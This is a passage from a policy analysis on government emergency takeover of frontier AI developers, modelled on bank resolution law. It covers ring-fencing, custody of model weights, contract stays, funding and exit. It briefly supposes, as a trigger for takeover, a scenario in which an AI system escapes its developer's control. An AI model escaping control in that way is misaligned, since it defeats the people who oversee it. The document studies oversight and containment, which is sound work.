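| Money | A separate account with 90 days of running costs | Advertising and cloud profits | A binding promise from the parent to fund the AI company during a takeover |

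Where the model's weights are held matters most. If the search engine ran its own copy of the model, an authority that controlled the AI company could not switch that copy off. The search engine should therefore send each question to the AI company and get back an answer, which requires the AI company to run the model on its own machines or on leased machines for which only its staff hold the access keys.

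A smaller model trained on a frontier model's answers could still have some of the frontier model's dangerous abilities. The AI company would have to test the smaller model before releasing it to the rest of the group, just as it would before a public release.

The price the rest of the group pays to use the AI company's models determines whether the company could survive alone. Suppose the group's products use a quadrillion tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) a month. At 50 cents per million tokens, the AI company would earn $6 billion a year from them. At 10 cents it would earn $1.2 billion, so the parent could use a low price to deprive it of money without breaking any other rule. Section 23B's test, the terms an unrelated customer would get, is a good starting point, but it is hard to apply here because no unrelated customer buys that much. An outside auditor would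 therefore have to check the group's discount.

The AI company would also lose the benefit of sharing chips. Suppose its needs vary between 200,000 and 600,000 chips, and those of the group's other products vary between 300,000 and 700,000. If the two rarely peak at the same time, a shared fleet of 900,000 might be enough. Two separate fleets would need 1.3 million, and at $30,000 each the extra 400,000 would cost $12 billion. In the table, the AI company therefore gets only enough chips for an emergency and can lease the rest. The lease would have to continue during a takeover, or the parent could stop the AI company's work by taking back the leased chips.

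Losing the parent's profits might be worse. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX's AI business made capital investments of $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of about $7.6 billion. Cut off from the group, it would have needed almost $9 billion that quarter, before operating costs such as salaries and electricity. A conservator could reduce the gap by pausing construction, since securing existing models doesn't require new data centres, but the unit would fall behind its competitors.

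### Whether separation is practical

DeepMind's history suggests that conglomerates will resist separation. Google bought the company in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to combine their researchers and computing power.

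Ring-fencing one unit also interferes with how AI is developed. Google designs its AI chips alongside its models, and product teams find faults that researchers fix in the next version, so some people belong on both sides of the boundary. Ring-fencing can also take years. British banks had more than five years between the passage of the law and the deadline. A developer might reorganise several times in that period, as xAI's merger shows, so a boundary that made sense when Congress drew it could soon split a team.

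A law that ring-fenced only the AI units of conglomerates might also put the conglomerates at a disadvantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their researchers, products and customer data together while Google could not.

OpenAI and Anthropic show that a frontier developer can work without a parent's data centres. Both rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, roughly as a ring-fenced AI company would. Renting is expensive, as Anthropic's infrastructure commitments show. xAI, by contrast, had billions of dollars in debt when it joined SpaceX, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) called the merger a lifeline. These cases suggest that a full ring-fence is possible for a successful developer but might ruin a weaker one, which could then need a rescue.

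A lighter version would copy the service companies that banks use. The conglomerate would leave its researchers and product teams where they are and move a few essential functions into a separate subsidiary. This custody company would store the weights, hold the encryption keys, and control the systems that run the models and start large training runs. It might need only a few hundred staff. The laboratory and the search engine would both be its customers and would keep sharing chips.

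In an emergency, the authority would take over only the custody company. It could switch off one model, keep another running for hospitals and stop new training, while Alphabet's or Meta's managers continued to run everything else. The government would not take over the advertising business or have access to people's emails or search results.

The custody company would give the authority much less than a full takeover. The researchers would still work for the parent, which could tell them not to help. They could also try to train a similar model on machines outside the custody company's control. The law would have to forbid the group from training or storing a frontier model anywhere else, and inspectors would have to look for hidden copies. The custody company should have its own administrators and a tested way to run without the parent's login systems, to avoid the dependence that made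 SVB's British subsidiary fail.

For most conglomerates, this seems a better first step than a full ring-fence because it secures the weights without breaking up the research. The authority could test it once a year by having the custody company stop a model without the parent's staff taking part. If the group repeatedly failed the test, the authority could order it to move the whole AI unit into a separate company, using a power like the one in EU bank law. The prospect of such an order would give a conglomerate good reason to make the lighter version work.

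## Keeping contracts in force during a takeover

An authority could take control of the right company and still lose the goods and services that company buys from others. Many commercial contracts let one party terminate if the other becomes insolvent or comes under new control. Suppliers want these clauses to protect themselves from unpaid bills. In a takeover, a supplier could use one to cut off a developer's computing power just as the authority is trying to keep the developer's services running.

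### Lehman's derivatives

Bank regulators learned from Lehman Brothers' failure how much damage these clauses can do. Fleming and Sarkar's *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* puts the face value of Lehman's derivatives at about $35 trillion, roughly 5 percent of the world total. Lehman's main derivatives subsidiary filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the parent. But the parent had guaranteed almost all the group's derivatives, so its own filing counted as a default on them. Within two months, 733,000 of more than 900,000 trades had ended.

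Counterparties could choose whether to terminate their contracts with Lehman. Those that Lehman owed money generally did, while those that owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts alive but refused to make the regular payments, on the grounds that Lehman had defaulted. Both sides then had to agree on what each trade was worth. They had settled only 6 percent of the contracts by July 2009 and 84 percent by the end of 2012.

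Lehman's abrupt bankruptcy reportedly cost its creditors as much as $75 billion, including $48 billion owed on derivatives that an orderly unwinding could have saved. Fleming and Sarkar note that others dispute the derivatives loss because some counterparties had overstated their claims, which the court later overturned.

### How bank contracts survive a takeover

Title II's short stay on derivatives ends at 5 p.m. Eastern time on the business day after the FDIC's appointment. The FDIC therefore has 72 hours if it takes over at 5 p.m. on a Friday, but only 32 if it takes over at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday. In the EU, the resolution authority can suspend termination rights until midnight at the end of the business day after it publishes its decision, which adds seven hours in both cases.

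The FDIC uses this time to decide which contracts to move to the bridge company. It must move all of a counterparty's derivatives or none, so it can't move only the profitable ones. It can also hold counterparties to their contracts with subsidiaries, despite the parent's failure, if it transfers the parent's guarantee or otherwise protects the counterparties before the deadline.

The stay on terminating derivatives is short because their prices move constantly, and a counterparty can't limit its losses while it is locked in. Most other contracts don't carry this risk, and Title II generally bars counterparties from terminating them for 90 days without the FDIC's consent. An AI developer depends almost entirely on ordinary contracts, so the 90-day stay is the better model for a takeover.

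The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard derivatives contract, drew up a protocol to make the stays hold for contracts under foreign law. Eighteen large banks signed it in 2014, and a broader version followed in 2015. Each bank that signs amends its contracts with all the other signatories at once and agrees to respect the stays in their home countries. The protocols also cover ordinary American bankruptcy. If a parent company files, counterparties of its subsidiaries must wait 48 hours or until 5 p.m. on the next business day, whichever is later, before they can terminate their contracts because of the filing. They lose that right if a sound company takes over the parent's guarantee.

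Investment funds had little reason to accept limits on their termination rights voluntarily, so in 2017 American regulators required the largest banks to put these limits into their contracts. A fund that refused would then have had trouble trading with any of those banks. ISDA published a protocol for such clients in 2018.

Banks also need their technology suppliers to keep serving them during a resolution. In the EU, a supplier can't end its contract because of a resolution as long as the bank keeps meeting its main obligations, such as payment. British and EU regulators expect banks to write similar protection into important service contracts, including those under foreign law. Under the American rule on living wills, a critical operation includes the services and support behind it, according to *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

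A stay only prevents the other side from ending a contract because of the takeover. The firm must still pay its bills and meet its other obligations, so a stay is of little use to an authority without money. A stay also does not renew contracts that expire or make customers buy more.

### The contracts a developer depends on

The table lists the contracts that would matter most in a takeover and the kinds of clause that could end them. The asset map would record the actual terms.

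| Contract | Clause that could end it | Would a stay help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Insolvency, a missed payment, harmful use, or ordinary notice | Yes, if the developer keeps paying |
| Chip supply and leases | Default on the rent or a change of control | Yes |
| Data-centre leases | The tenant's insolvency | Yes, but it must also bind the landlord's lenders |
| Power | A missed payment or a failure to provide a deposit | Partly; the utility may still want security |
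| Data and software licences | A ban on transfers, or a change of control | Yes; keeping the same legal company also avoids a transfer |
| Partners' rights to models | A change of control or a breach by the developer | Yes, but the authority may want to suspend the partner's access |
| Enterprise customers | Short notice or none | Very little |
| Employment and share awards | Resignation; awards that pay out early on a change of control | Only for the share awards |

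Most of OpenAI's computing contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Anthropic's terms are better known because of its share offering. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic must spend at least $276 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, with an exception for some undelivered Microsoft capacity. These terms protect the suppliers' income, but an authority taking over a developer would care more about when the suppliers could leave.

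CoreWeave's published *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI lets the cloud company suspend service only on a few grounds, such as a court injunction or a binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave. CoreWeave therefore couldn't suspend service merely because it was worried about OpenAI's future. But OpenAI also promises that it will remain "not insolvent or bankrupt" throughout the contract's term, so a bankruptcy would put it in breach even if it had paid every bill. CoreWeave later assigned part of the agreement to a company that borrows money for it, according to a financing document on Boardroom Alpha. A stay that bound only CoreWeave might therefore leave its lenders free to act.

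Suppliers can also hurt a developer without ending their contracts. Anthropic pays its rent on Broadcom's chips with notes that carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if it issues them during a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A takeover alone should not start such a period. Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older loans. According to Zinner, when the loans mature, Amazon may choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic for other business. If a takeover made those loans due early, the authority could lose income it was counting on.

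A stay would do little to keep customers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since their dispute began (Fortune, 2026). The authority would have to persuade customers that the service would continue.

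### Renting from a rival

Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models. The rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either company can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other. Elon Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea. SpaceX told American regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

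Musk has also claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune noted that SpaceX's press release did not mention such a clause. The software developer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

Suppose another developer rents 200,000 chips from a rival at the same monthly price, about $103 million a day, and 100,000 from other suppliers. The rival can end its contract with 90 days' notice, or immediately if anyone else takes control of the developer. The developer's managers defy an order to block a dangerous model, and the authority takes over at 5 p.m. on Friday. With that model off and all training paused, the authority needs 150,000 chips to serve customers at Monday's busiest hour.

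| Time | Without a stay | With a stay |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 p.m. | The rival gives notice that it is leaving at once | The notice has no effect; the authority promises in writing to pay |
| Friday night | Engineers hurry to copy weights and records off the rival's machines | Engineers switch off the dangerous model and leave the others where they are |
| Saturday | The rival cuts off access, and the authority can't check what remains on its machines | The authority's staff count the copies of the weights and replace administrators |
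| Sunday | Engineers squeeze the safe models onto the other 100,000 chips | Engineers test the safe models and confirm that the dangerous one is still off |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Hospitals come first; a third of demand at the busiest hour goes unmet | Customers of the safe models notice little |
| Monday, 5 p.m. | The rival is using the chips to train its own model | The authority has run up a bill of about $310 million and still has the chips |

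The authority could manage a shortfall of a third of peak demand by serving essential customers first. Losing access to the rival's machines is worse, because the authority took over the company to secure its models and, without that access, can no longer account for every copy.

A stay as short as the one for derivatives would also end on Monday at 5 p.m. A 90-day stay would avoid this, but if the law blocked only terminations caused by the takeover, the rival could still give its ordinary notice on Friday and withdraw the chips on day 90. If a judge had extended public control to 180 days, the authority would lose two-thirds of its computing power halfway through.

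### A model clause

Developers could write the following terms into their contracts with important suppliers:

1. A takeover under the AI resolution law does not let the supplier terminate, suspend service, raise prices, demand new security or call in loans early.
2. The supplier continues on the existing terms until 30 days after public control ends, and no ordinary notice of termination takes effect before then.
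3. The developer pays weekly for what it uses after the takeover. If it misses a payment, the supplier must give the authority three business days to pay before suspending service.
4. The supplier gives the authority control of the developer's accounts and preserves all weights and records until the authority releases them.
5. If the authority orders the supplier to stop particular machines, it does so without warning the developer's former managers, and it owes no damages for obeying.
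6. These terms bind the supplier's affiliates and lenders, and anyone who takes over the contract.

The second term places a heavy burden on a rival, which might have to supply a competitor for seven months after deciding to leave. If the rival had already promised the chips to another customer, the authority should cover its reasonable losses.

A contract between the two companies is enough for the first four terms, and a foreign court may enforce a contractual promise more readily than an American order. AI developers would need fewer signatures than the banks did, because a few suppliers hold much of the business. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon hold about $848 billion of the $1.57 trillion in signed computing contracts that AIStockWire counts. But chips are scarce, so a developer can't easily insist on a clause that its supplier dislikes. Congress could solve this the way bank regulators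 did, by barring designated developers from signing important new contracts without the clause.

Only a statute could change an existing contract if the supplier refuses, and Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036. The last two terms also need a statute, because a contract between two companies can't bind a lender that never signed it or protect a supplier from lawsuits by others. The Defense Production Act might let the government order a cloud company to keep serving a developer. But Rozenshtein noted in February that the Act's latest extension ran only through September 2026, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent regime.

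### Services the authority may need to stop

In any emergency, the authority would want to keep some services running, including power, security monitoring, storage for the weights, the engineers' access and the safe models that essential customers use. It might need to stop the dangerous model, any agents running on it, new training runs and copies that a partner operates. Under terms announced in October 2025, for example, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032, so taking over OpenAI would not by itself switch off a model that Microsoft was running.

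Bank stays don't cover this second group, because they were designed for cases where the danger comes from services stopping. They prevent a supplier from ending its contract but don't let the authority order it to switch something off. EU law comes closest, since it lets an authority briefly suspend a bank's payments as well as its counterparties' right to end their contracts. But that power keeps money in the bank and doesn't stop a harmful service.

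Existing contracts could hinder a takeover. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it obey a regulator that oversees CoreWeave, but an authority with power only over AI developers might not qualify. CoreWeave must also tell OpenAI at once about any reason for a suspension unless the law forbids it, which could warn managers the authority is about to remove. The statute should therefore let the authority give orders directly to cloud companies and partners, and keep those orders secret for a few hours.

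Stopping a model would also break the developer's contracts with customers. Title II lets the FDIC cancel burdensome contracts, but the other party can claim damages. A solvent developer would have to pay those claims in full, though an insolvent firm may pay only part of them. Congress could entitle customers to refunds for services they had paid for but not received, and bar further claims against the developer for obeying the order to stop. The developer would still owe its suppliers minimum payments for idle chips.

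A legal stay cannot keep employees at work. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts. The law could stop a takeover from making share awards pay out early, which would remove one reason to leave immediately. Employees lose Anthropic's special voting shares if they join a competitor, but the shares have no economic value, so few people would remain just to keep them. Engineers could still resign during the takeover, so the authority would have to rely on trained deputies and on persuading people to remain.

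## Funding the firm and ending public control

A stay keeps suppliers in place only while the firm pays its bills, so an authority needs money from the first weekend. Title II provides it through Treasury loans and sets a deadline for ending public control. An AI law could copy the deadline more easily than the financing, because a developer's most valuable asset may be a model that nobody should be allowed to buy.

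### What the FDIC can borrow

The FDIC can initially borrow up to 10 percent of the failed group's assets. After 30 days, or sooner if the FDIC finishes its valuation, it can borrow up to 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The regulation, eCFR's *Maximum obligation limitation*, defines fair value as what the assets would fetch in an orderly sale. It counts the FDIC's guarantees as borrowing and excludes any asset the law prevents the company from selling.

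If an insolvent AI developer reported assets of $100 billion, the authority could borrow $10 billion at first. Model weights would count towards fair value but add little to reported assets, because American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense. If the chips, data centres and cash were worth $60 billion and the weights $40 billion, the second limit would be $90 billion. It would fall to $54 billion if the law barred the sale of the weights because the model was dangerous. The authority would then be able to borrow less to secure a dangerous model than a harmless one. An AI law should instead base the limit on the cost of keeping the firm secure and its essential services running.

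Under the U.S. Code, the Treasury must add a surcharge to the loans that brings their interest rate above the average for corporate bonds of similar length. To borrow under the second limit, the FDIC must also show that asset sales and levies will repay the debt on schedule, and send the repayment plan to two committees of Congress.

### Who pays it back

Secured lenders have first claim on their collateral. The receivership then pays everyone else in this order:

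1. The receiver's own expenses
2. Money owed to the United States, including the Treasury's loans
3. Employees' unpaid wages, up to a cap
4. Contributions to employee benefit plans, also capped
5. General creditors, such as suppliers and most bondholders
6. Subordinated creditors
7. Pay owed to senior executives and directors
8. Shareholders

The cap on priority wage claims is $11,725 per person before adjustment for inflation, about four days' pay for an engineer who earns $1 million a year. A bridge company would keep paying current salaries, but staff owed large bonuses by the old company would have to wait for them with the general creditors.

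Suppose the receivership of a failed developer raises $50 billion. It pays $1 billion in expenses, $22 billion to the Treasury, and $1 billion in wages and benefits. General creditors share the remaining $26 billion. If the company owed them $65 billion, they get 40 cents on the dollar and everyone below them gets nothing. If the receivership raises only $20 billion, the Treasury gets $19 billion and is $3 billion short.

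To cover a shortfall, the FDIC would first recover money from creditors who had received more than their share, except for payments that kept essential operations running. It would then charge financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets, at higher rates for larger and riskier ones. It must repay each Treasury loan within 60 months, unless the Treasury agrees that a delay would prevent serious harm to the financial system.

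The EU collects the money in advance. Banks in the 21 countries of its banking union pay into the Single Resolution Fund, which must hold at least 1 percent of the deposits those countries insure. The Single Resolution Board puts the fund at more than €81 billion at the end of 2025, enough to excuse banks from contributing for a third year in a row. This money is available immediately, and a bank that fails will usually have paid into it. But the fund is smaller than the CHF 100 billion credit line that Swiss officials had ready for Credit Suisse alone.

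### Six months at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It spent about $7 billion a month and lost about $3.6 billion. At that rate, it would lose $21.8 billion over six months of public control.

This is only a rough guide to the cash an authority would need. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), points out that an operating loss is not the same as money leaving the company, and that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Staff might not want shares in a company under public control, and paying them in cash instead would raise the six-month gap to $27 billion. Spending on new data centres could raise it further.

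Stopping training while keeping paid services open would save less than it seems. The table assumes, for illustration, that training and research account for half of OpenAI's costs, but this is not a reported figure.

| Six months of public control, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Costs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 20.0 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
| Training stops and all its costs end | 20.0 | 20.9 | 0.9 |
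| Training stops, but the authority can avoid only a third of its costs | 20.0 | 34.8 | 14.8 |
| The same, and the company loses a quarter of its revenue | 15.0 | 34.8 | 19.8 |

The last two rows are more realistic than the second, because the company would still owe minimum payments for idle chips and would want to keep its researchers. The authority could rent the idle chips to other developers, but that might help a competitor train an equally dangerous model.

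Anthropic looks much cheaper to run. In the same quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, and at that rate it would lose only about $1.1 billion over six months. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, which exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

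If Anthropic paid the $895.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $7.5 billion a month, more than its total spending of $5.8 billion a month in the third quarter. Over six months it would owe $44.8 billion, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $33.9 billion. The actual payments will probably start lower and rise, because suppliers are still building much of the capacity. Anthropic is relying on growth to make these payments, and a takeover could stop that growth. The company could still pay for six months of public control itself, since it had roughly $250 billion after its share sales in November.

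### A fund, a levy or the Treasury

A solvent developer should cover its own running costs during a takeover, as it would have anyway. But officials who are spending a company's money have little reason to leave quickly. The authority should therefore pay its staff and advisers from its own budget, and the government should compensate the company if a court later finds the takeover unlawful.

An insolvent developer needs outside money. A prepaid fund of $11 billion would cover a shortfall the size of OpenAI's for three months. Five developers could build it in five years by paying about $440 million each a year, with higher rates for those with worse security. Like the Digital Stability Fund that New Consensus proposes, it would make the industry pay before anyone knew which company would fail. However, one large failure could empty it. The fund would be separate from the mutual insurer that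 Trout favours, which would mainly cover catastrophic damage rather than keep a failed developer open.

A levy collected after a failure avoids leaving money idle for years, but the failed company contributes nothing. Title II can spread a loss over many financial companies, while an AI levy might fall on four or five competitors. If an industry-wide crash caused the failure, those competitors would be short of money too. Charging chipmakers and cloud companies as well would spread the cost and include businesses that profit from the developers' spending.

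Only the Treasury could lend enough over a weekend. But the Treasury Secretary, who must approve the FDIC's plan before the agency can draw on the fund, could use the money to influence how the authority ran the company. For an AI developer, the law should fix the loan's purposes in advance and forbid conditions on who may use the models. The Treasury could then supply cash for the first few weeks, the prepaid fund could cover ongoing losses after that, and a broad levy could cover whatever remained unpaid.

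### What a bridge company takes over

A bridge company can take on some of the failed firm's debts as well as its assets. When a large bank fails, the FDIC expects to transfer secured debts along with their collateral, and perhaps money owed to suppliers the business needs. The liabilities it transfers can't exceed the assets.

The FDIC appoints directors to the bridge's board and can remove them at will. The bridge needs no capital of its own, pays no taxes and can obtain a pause of up to 45 days in lawsuits over what it took on. These privileges would give an AI bridge company an advantage over its competitors, which is another reason to limit how long it exists. By law, a bridge is not a federal agency and working for one does not make someone a federal employee, so an AI bridge could keep paying engineers industry salaries.

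Title II also lets the FDIC cancel a lease, leaving the landlord with a claim for rent up to the cancellation but no damages for the remaining years. Under a similar AI law, a bridge company could give up leased data centres it did not need. Their owners, and the banks, insurers and pension funds that lent to those owners, would bear the loss, so cancelling too many leases at once could spread the crisis.

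With all three of its one-year extensions, a bridge can last five years. It can end sooner in several ways:

- **Sale:** the bridge merges with another company, or a buyer takes over nearly all its assets or liabilities.
- **Share issue:** the FDIC sells the bridge's shares to investors, or gives the failed firm's creditors shares in a successor. It may end the bridge's status after selling a majority to another company, and the status ends automatically once a buyer other than the FDIC or another bridge holds 80 percent.
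- **Winding up:** the FDIC dissolves the bridge and sells what is left. It must start doing this if time runs out.

Each exit would work differently for an AI developer than for a bank. Title II cuts the usual antitrust waiting period for a sale to 15 days, which is too short when almost any qualified buyer is a competitor. The FDIC doubts that investors could quickly absorb a controlling stake in a giant bank. A share sale might be easier for an AI developer, since Anthropic's public offering raised about $94 billion, though investors would be more cautious about a developer that had just failed. The FDIC expects an exchange of creditors' claims for shares to take nine months. That delay would hurt an AI developer, since jhallard thinks a leading model can fall behind in three. Winding up the firm would be the simplest exit for the authority, but customers would need time to move, and the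 authority would still have to decide what to do with the model weights.

### Leaving when the reason was danger

The FDIC plans to return a bank to private owners only after it has dealt with the cause of the failure and the bank no longer threatens financial stability. Audited accounts can show that a bank has enough capital again. If the law required proof that an AI developer's model is harmless, public control might never end, because no test can provide that proof. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose problem was easier to measure, were still in conservatorship 17 years after the government took control of them.

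The law could avoid this by treating the company and the model separately. The dormant share would expire after at most 180 days, and the owners would get their company back. An order blocking one dangerous model could continue for as long as a court found the evidence justified it. Officials would then have no reason to keep running the whole company just to block one model.

The conditions for returning the company should match the reason for the takeover. If its security was weak, outside specialists should have tried and failed to steal a harmless file as large as the model weights. If its managers defied an order, the board should replace those responsible and the company should obey the order for 60 days. If a system escaped control, engineers should be able to explain why, reproduce the behaviour safely and show that their fix stops it. A few weeks without another incident would not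 be enough, because a company can miss the significance of a warning for longer than that, as OpenAI did in 2026.

The authority should not hold the firm to a higher safety standard than it accepts from other developers. Otherwise it could keep control of one company indefinitely because its models have capabilities that competitors also sell. If the industry's standard is too low, the government should raise it for every developer.

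| Outcome | When it would apply | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand the company back | It is solvent and has fixed the cause of the takeover | Independent testers confirm the fix, and an inspector general accounts for every copy the government made |
| Sell it | It is insolvent and a suitable buyer exists | The buyer passes the same security tests and a full competition review |
| Keep it public | It is insolvent, no safe buyer exists, and customers cannot move essential services elsewhere | Congress approves, former owners receive any compensation due, and an independent board reviews the decision every two years |
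| Retire a model | Nobody can explain or fix the danger, and restrictions would not contain it | Two independent teams agree, a judge approves, and essential customers get help to move |

Permanent public ownership would be a last resort here, whereas New Consensus would turn every failed developer into a public research institute. The authority could still retire one model and return or sell the rest of the company.

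At least one copy of a retired model should be kept at first, because deletion destroys evidence and can't be undone. If thieves already have the weights, researchers may also need the original to work out how to defend against the stolen copy. But any copy that is kept could be stolen too, so the authority could delete all but one, encrypt that one, store it offline, and divide the key among the company, the authority and a court. A judge could order the remaining copy deleted once the investigations and lawsuits had ended.

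A company returning to its owners should regain its powers in stages. For the last 30 days of public control, its board could run the finances and hire staff while the authority kept its veto over releases and the movement of weights. On the final day, the authority's directors would leave and the company would change every access key. Suppliers would have to keep supplying the company for another 30 days.

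## Takeovers that cross borders

A government's orders bind people and property on its own territory. If an American authority took over OpenAI, a judge in Dublin or the owner of a data centre in Abu Dhabi would have no general duty to obey, because courts usually decline to enforce another state's public law. Large banks pose the same problem, which regulators have tried to solve with standing groups of officials, laws that recognise foreign takeovers, and contracts in which counterparties accept a takeover in advance.

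### How a bank takeover gains force abroad

The home authority of each globally important bank leads the bank's crisis management group. According to the standard in Better Regulation's *Crisis Management Groups (CMGs)* (2024), the group should include the supervisors, central banks, resolution authorities, finance ministries and guarantee schemes of every country where the bank has a unit that matters to its resolution. The members also sign a written agreement for that bank, which sets out their roles and what they will tell each other before and during a crisis. But Better Regulation's *Legal framework conditions for cross-border cooperation* (2024) shows that the standard reserves each country's right to "discretionary national action" if cooperation fails.

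A recognition law goes further, because it gives a foreign authority's decision legal effect. Within the EU, one member state's resolution of a bank automatically takes effect in all the others. EU authorities can also recognise a resolution from outside the EU, but they may refuse if it would threaten local financial stability, treat local creditors worse or cost the public a lot of money. Britain has similar rules. The Bank of England decides, with the Treasury's approval, whether to recognise a foreign resolution in whole or in part. Financial Institutions News notes that this power can give legal force to a foreign takeover that affects a bank's British branch. Recognition matters for a branch because, unlike a subsidiary, it is part of the foreign company.

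American law has no equivalent for large foreign banks. Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code lets courts recognise foreign insolvency proceedings, but it excludes foreign banks that have a branch or agency in the United States. A foreign authority would depend on American judges choosing to defer to it. New York's state regulator could also seize the bank's New York branch and use its assets to pay that branch's creditors first.

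Contracts fill some of these gaps. The ISDA protocols extend stays to derivatives under foreign law, and bonds can include a clause in which the buyer accepts a bail-in by the issuer's home authority. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) treat such clauses as critical until countries pass recognition laws, and as a useful addition afterwards. Schwarcz (2014) argued that statutes remove cross-border obstacles more effectively than contracts, which seems right because a contract binds only the people who sign it.

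Existing recognition laws cover banks or insolvency proceedings, so they would do little for a government that takes over a solvent AI developer because of the danger it poses.

### Credit Suisse's crisis management group

Credit Suisse's group worked well for the countries inside it. FINMA gave the members the valuations, the draft resolution order, its plan for restructuring the bank afterwards and a timetable of each authority's tasks, and told them about the possible merger with UBS. The Financial Stability Board reports that the foreign authorities involved, including the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, confirmed they were ready to support a resolution.

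Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and New York's banking regulator, joined the group late because FINMA invited them only in November 2022, after the first run on the bank. The SEC then took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the group's cooperation agreements themselves.

The SEC mattered because Americans held a significant portion of the bonds that FINMA planned to turn into shares. Under US securities law, such a conversion counts as a sale of the new shares. The company must either register them, which requires a prospectus and updated audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption. The most likely exemption requires the same company to have issued both the bonds and the shares, and to give the shares only to existing bondholders. It also bars the company from paying anyone to persuade bondholders to take part.

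The SEC does not confirm in advance that a company qualifies for an exemption, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. Even with an exemption, it would have needed to give investors accurate information about its new finances, which SEC staff thought would be hard to compile over a weekend. The rules applied to every bond an American held, whatever its currency or governing law.

FINMA had found an approach that it expected to comply with both Swiss and American law, but never had to use it. The SEC has since given the Bank of England a no-action letter, in which SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a described plan. This helps Britain, but the problem remains for other countries. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) still listed cross-border bail-in among the main challenges, and the FSB has set up a task force on it led by an FDIC official.

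A government that took over an AI developer through a dormant share or a conservatorship would not be converting bonds, so it would mostly avoid this obstacle, but it could easily meet a similar one. The SEC's investor-protection rules could have held up a plan that the bank regulators had agreed on. A data protection regulator or an export-control office could likewise hold up the takeover of an AI developer, so both should be involved before an emergency.

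FINMA also contacted supervisors in the Asia-Pacific region, where markets open first on Monday, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded that wider outreach would have been desirable. When FINMA ordered the write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds, authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the EU had to issue statements to calm their own markets for such bonds. Under FSB (2015) guidance, crisis management groups are meant to balance efficiency against inclusiveness, so they can't include every authority. A later FSB survey found that contacts and confidentiality agreements arranged in normal times had helped authorities outside the groups.

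### How the Fortis rescue came apart

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank and insurer, was a harder test than Credit Suisse, whose home authority never had to ask another government for money. In June 2008 EU finance ministries, central banks and supervisors adopted a memorandum on cross-border crises. In the text published in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen, the parties promise to share information and assessments and to try to preserve financial stability "at a minimum cost".

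Fortis ran short of cash that September, after helping to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO at a very high price. On September 28 Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to invest €11.2 billion, each in the part of the bank in its own country. But customers kept withdrawing money, and on October 3 the Dutch government instead bought the Dutch businesses outright for €16.8 billion. Belgium took over the rest of the bank and agreed to sell most of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. Fortis's shareholders sued, and in December a Brussels court suspended the sale until they could vote on it. They approved a revised deal the following April.

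Each government answered to its own taxpayers, and the memorandum had no rule for who would pay. The governments could at least divide Fortis along national lines. If two governments disagreed over an AI developer, each could keep a complete copy of the model, and neither could be sure what the other was doing with its copy.

### An American order abroad

OpenAI is a good test case because it has a large presence outside the United States. In May 2025 it announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate, with the first part due to open in 2026. OpenAI does not publish where it keeps its models' weights, but any data centre that runs a model needs a copy of them. Microsoft also offers OpenAI's models from its own data centres in Europe.

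The table shows how an American takeover would affect different parts of the company. It assumes that Congress has passed a takeover law and that the Abu Dhabi site is running OpenAI's models.

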